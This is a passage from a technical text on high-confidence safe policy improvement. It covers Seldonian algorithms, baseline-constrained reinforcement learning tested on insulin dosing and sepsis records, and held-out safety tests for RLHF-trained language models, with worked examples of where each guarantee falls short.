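Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built such tests into a learning algorithm. The user sets a performance floor and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to any measurable kind of bad behaviour. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a fictional character, if

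Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the dataset, a(D) the solution that the algorithm returns, and g a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when the solution is unacceptable.

Their designs split the data in two. Candidate selection uses one part to choose a solution that looks good and seems likely to pass the safety test. The safety test uses the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate, and otherwise it returns "no solution found". An algorithm that relies on a convenient but false assumption, such as exactly normal averages, is only quasi-Seldonian, and the t-test on rare falls shows how much that distinction can matter.

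In the reinforcement learning version, g compares the new policy with the one that produced the data. The user can score an episode −1 if the undesirable event happened and 0 if it did not, which is an indicator cost with the sign reversed. The guarantee is then that the event becomes no more likely than before, so it ensures a limit of 1 per cent only if the old policy already met that limit.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tested this version on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, with one day per episode. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, although its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. But the measure of low blood sugar was graded and gave a signal far more often than a rare catastrophe would. An event with a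 daily probability of 1 per cent happens about 1.5 times in five months on average.

Returning no solution is safe only if the fallback is safe. For a robot, the fallback is usually the current controller, whose risk the operator can measure directly.

### Staying close to a known controller

Satija and colleagues object that nobody has a tractable way to estimate the concentrability coefficient in Le and colleagues' theorem. They instead use the current controller as a baseline and require the new policy to do at least as well on every objective, up to a small error. They don't claim that the result is optimal.

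Their main method, for problems with finitely many states, estimates the transition rule from the log. It then improves the policy in each state x subject to

Σ_a e(x, a) |π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)| ≤ ε,

where π_b is the baseline and e an error bar that shrinks with the number of records. The policy may change freely where data are plentiful and very little where they are scarce. In addition, no objective may get worse according to the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, no objective then loses more than εv_max/(1 − γ) from any state, where v_max is the largest possible total.

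Suppose the cautious controller has completed 1,000 jobs without a fall, which bounds its risk at 0.3 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent then leaves room for an increase of 0.7 percentage points, or 0.007. With γ = 0.99 and v_max = 1 for a one-off fall, ε must be at most 0.00007. If the error bars are 1.5/√(N + 1), they are 0.45 for the shortcut and 0.05 for the hallway, so the share of shortcuts can rise only from 1 per cent to about 1.014 per cent.

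In experiments, much larger values of ε worked. Satija and colleagues generated 100 random mazes with pits and logged between 10 and 2,000 trajectories in each. With δ = 0.1 and a tuned ε, fewer than 10 per cent of the policies were worse than the baseline on either objective. They also tried fixed values of ε from 0.01 upwards. At 0.01, the theorem's limit on the increase in discounted time spent in pits is 100, which is the largest total possible, so it does not explain the low failure rate.

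A second version uses importance weights and separate training and test sets, and divides δ among the objectives. The optimisation as printed applies the test during the search. If the search tries many policies on the same test data, some will pass by luck, so the guarantee holds only if a single candidate is tested or the test is corrected for repeated use.

Satija and colleagues also applied both methods to records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The records may not show the harm from an unusual treatment, so they assigned a cost to any treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in a given patient state. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. A policy trained only on survival recommended them in 562 of those states, and one of the constrained policies did so in 93. The survival-only policy had an estimated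 return of about 98 out of 100, compared with 65 for the clinicians. Nobody tried these policies on patients, and Satija and colleagues warn that the estimates are only a proxy.

### A held-out test for language models

For a language model, running the new policy can be harmless, because researchers can generate responses without showing them to anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses this to avoid importance weights. An episode is one prompt and one response, and a separately trained cost model scores how harmful the response is.

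Training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation below a threshold. The extra term makes the model more likely to pass the final check. That check computes a t-test upper bound on the average cost over held-out prompts and returns the model only if the bound is low enough. (As printed, the check compares the bound with zero for every threshold, which is too lenient when the threshold is negative.)

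In 30 trials with 1,000 training prompts and δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. The trials resampled the same data, so they were not independent, and even 30 independent successes would only bound the failure rate at 9.5 per cent. Another experiment used 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 for the test, with one trial per threshold. The method met all five thresholds, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the test, missed the two strictest.

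The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so it can hold even when one response is catastrophic. If 99 responses score −1 and one scores 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a threshold of 0. The zero point is also arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on which of two responses is more harmful, leaving out the terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate harmful from harmless scores. Adding 10 to every score would therefore fit the comparisons equally well.

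Counting catastrophic responses would suit rare harms better. If reviewers found none among the responses to 4,000 held-out prompts, the zero-failure bound would put the probability of one below 0.075 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The bound would hold only for prompts from the same distribution, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

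### Which assumptions remain

| Requirement | Learning theorem | Held-out test on old episodes | Trial of the policy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function class contains the true functions | Yes, except in tables | No | No |
| Data cover the policy | Assumed | Yes, but action probabilities reveal gaps | Automatic |
| Known probabilities for the logged actions | Usually no | Yes | No |
| Slack below the threshold | Usually yes | No | No |
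| Independent data | Usually, by record | By episode | By episode |
| Correct labels for catastrophes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same environment after deployment | Yes, except in robust methods | Yes | Yes |
| Result close to the best reward | Yes | No | No |

A held-out test on old episodes is most useful when the new policy differs from the old one in only a few decisions. Over long horizons, learning theorems can avoid weights that grow exponentially by using density ratios and value functions instead, but this requires assumptions about both that may be impossible to check from the logged data.

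The logged probabilities are easy to know when a program chose the actions, but hard to know when people did. Suppose the operator estimates that the cautious controller took the shortcut in 2 per cent of jobs when the true rate was 1 per cent. The largest weight then appears to be 10 instead of 20, and the operator accepts 2,995 safe jobs as proof of a 1 per cent limit when they support only a looser limit of 2 per cent.
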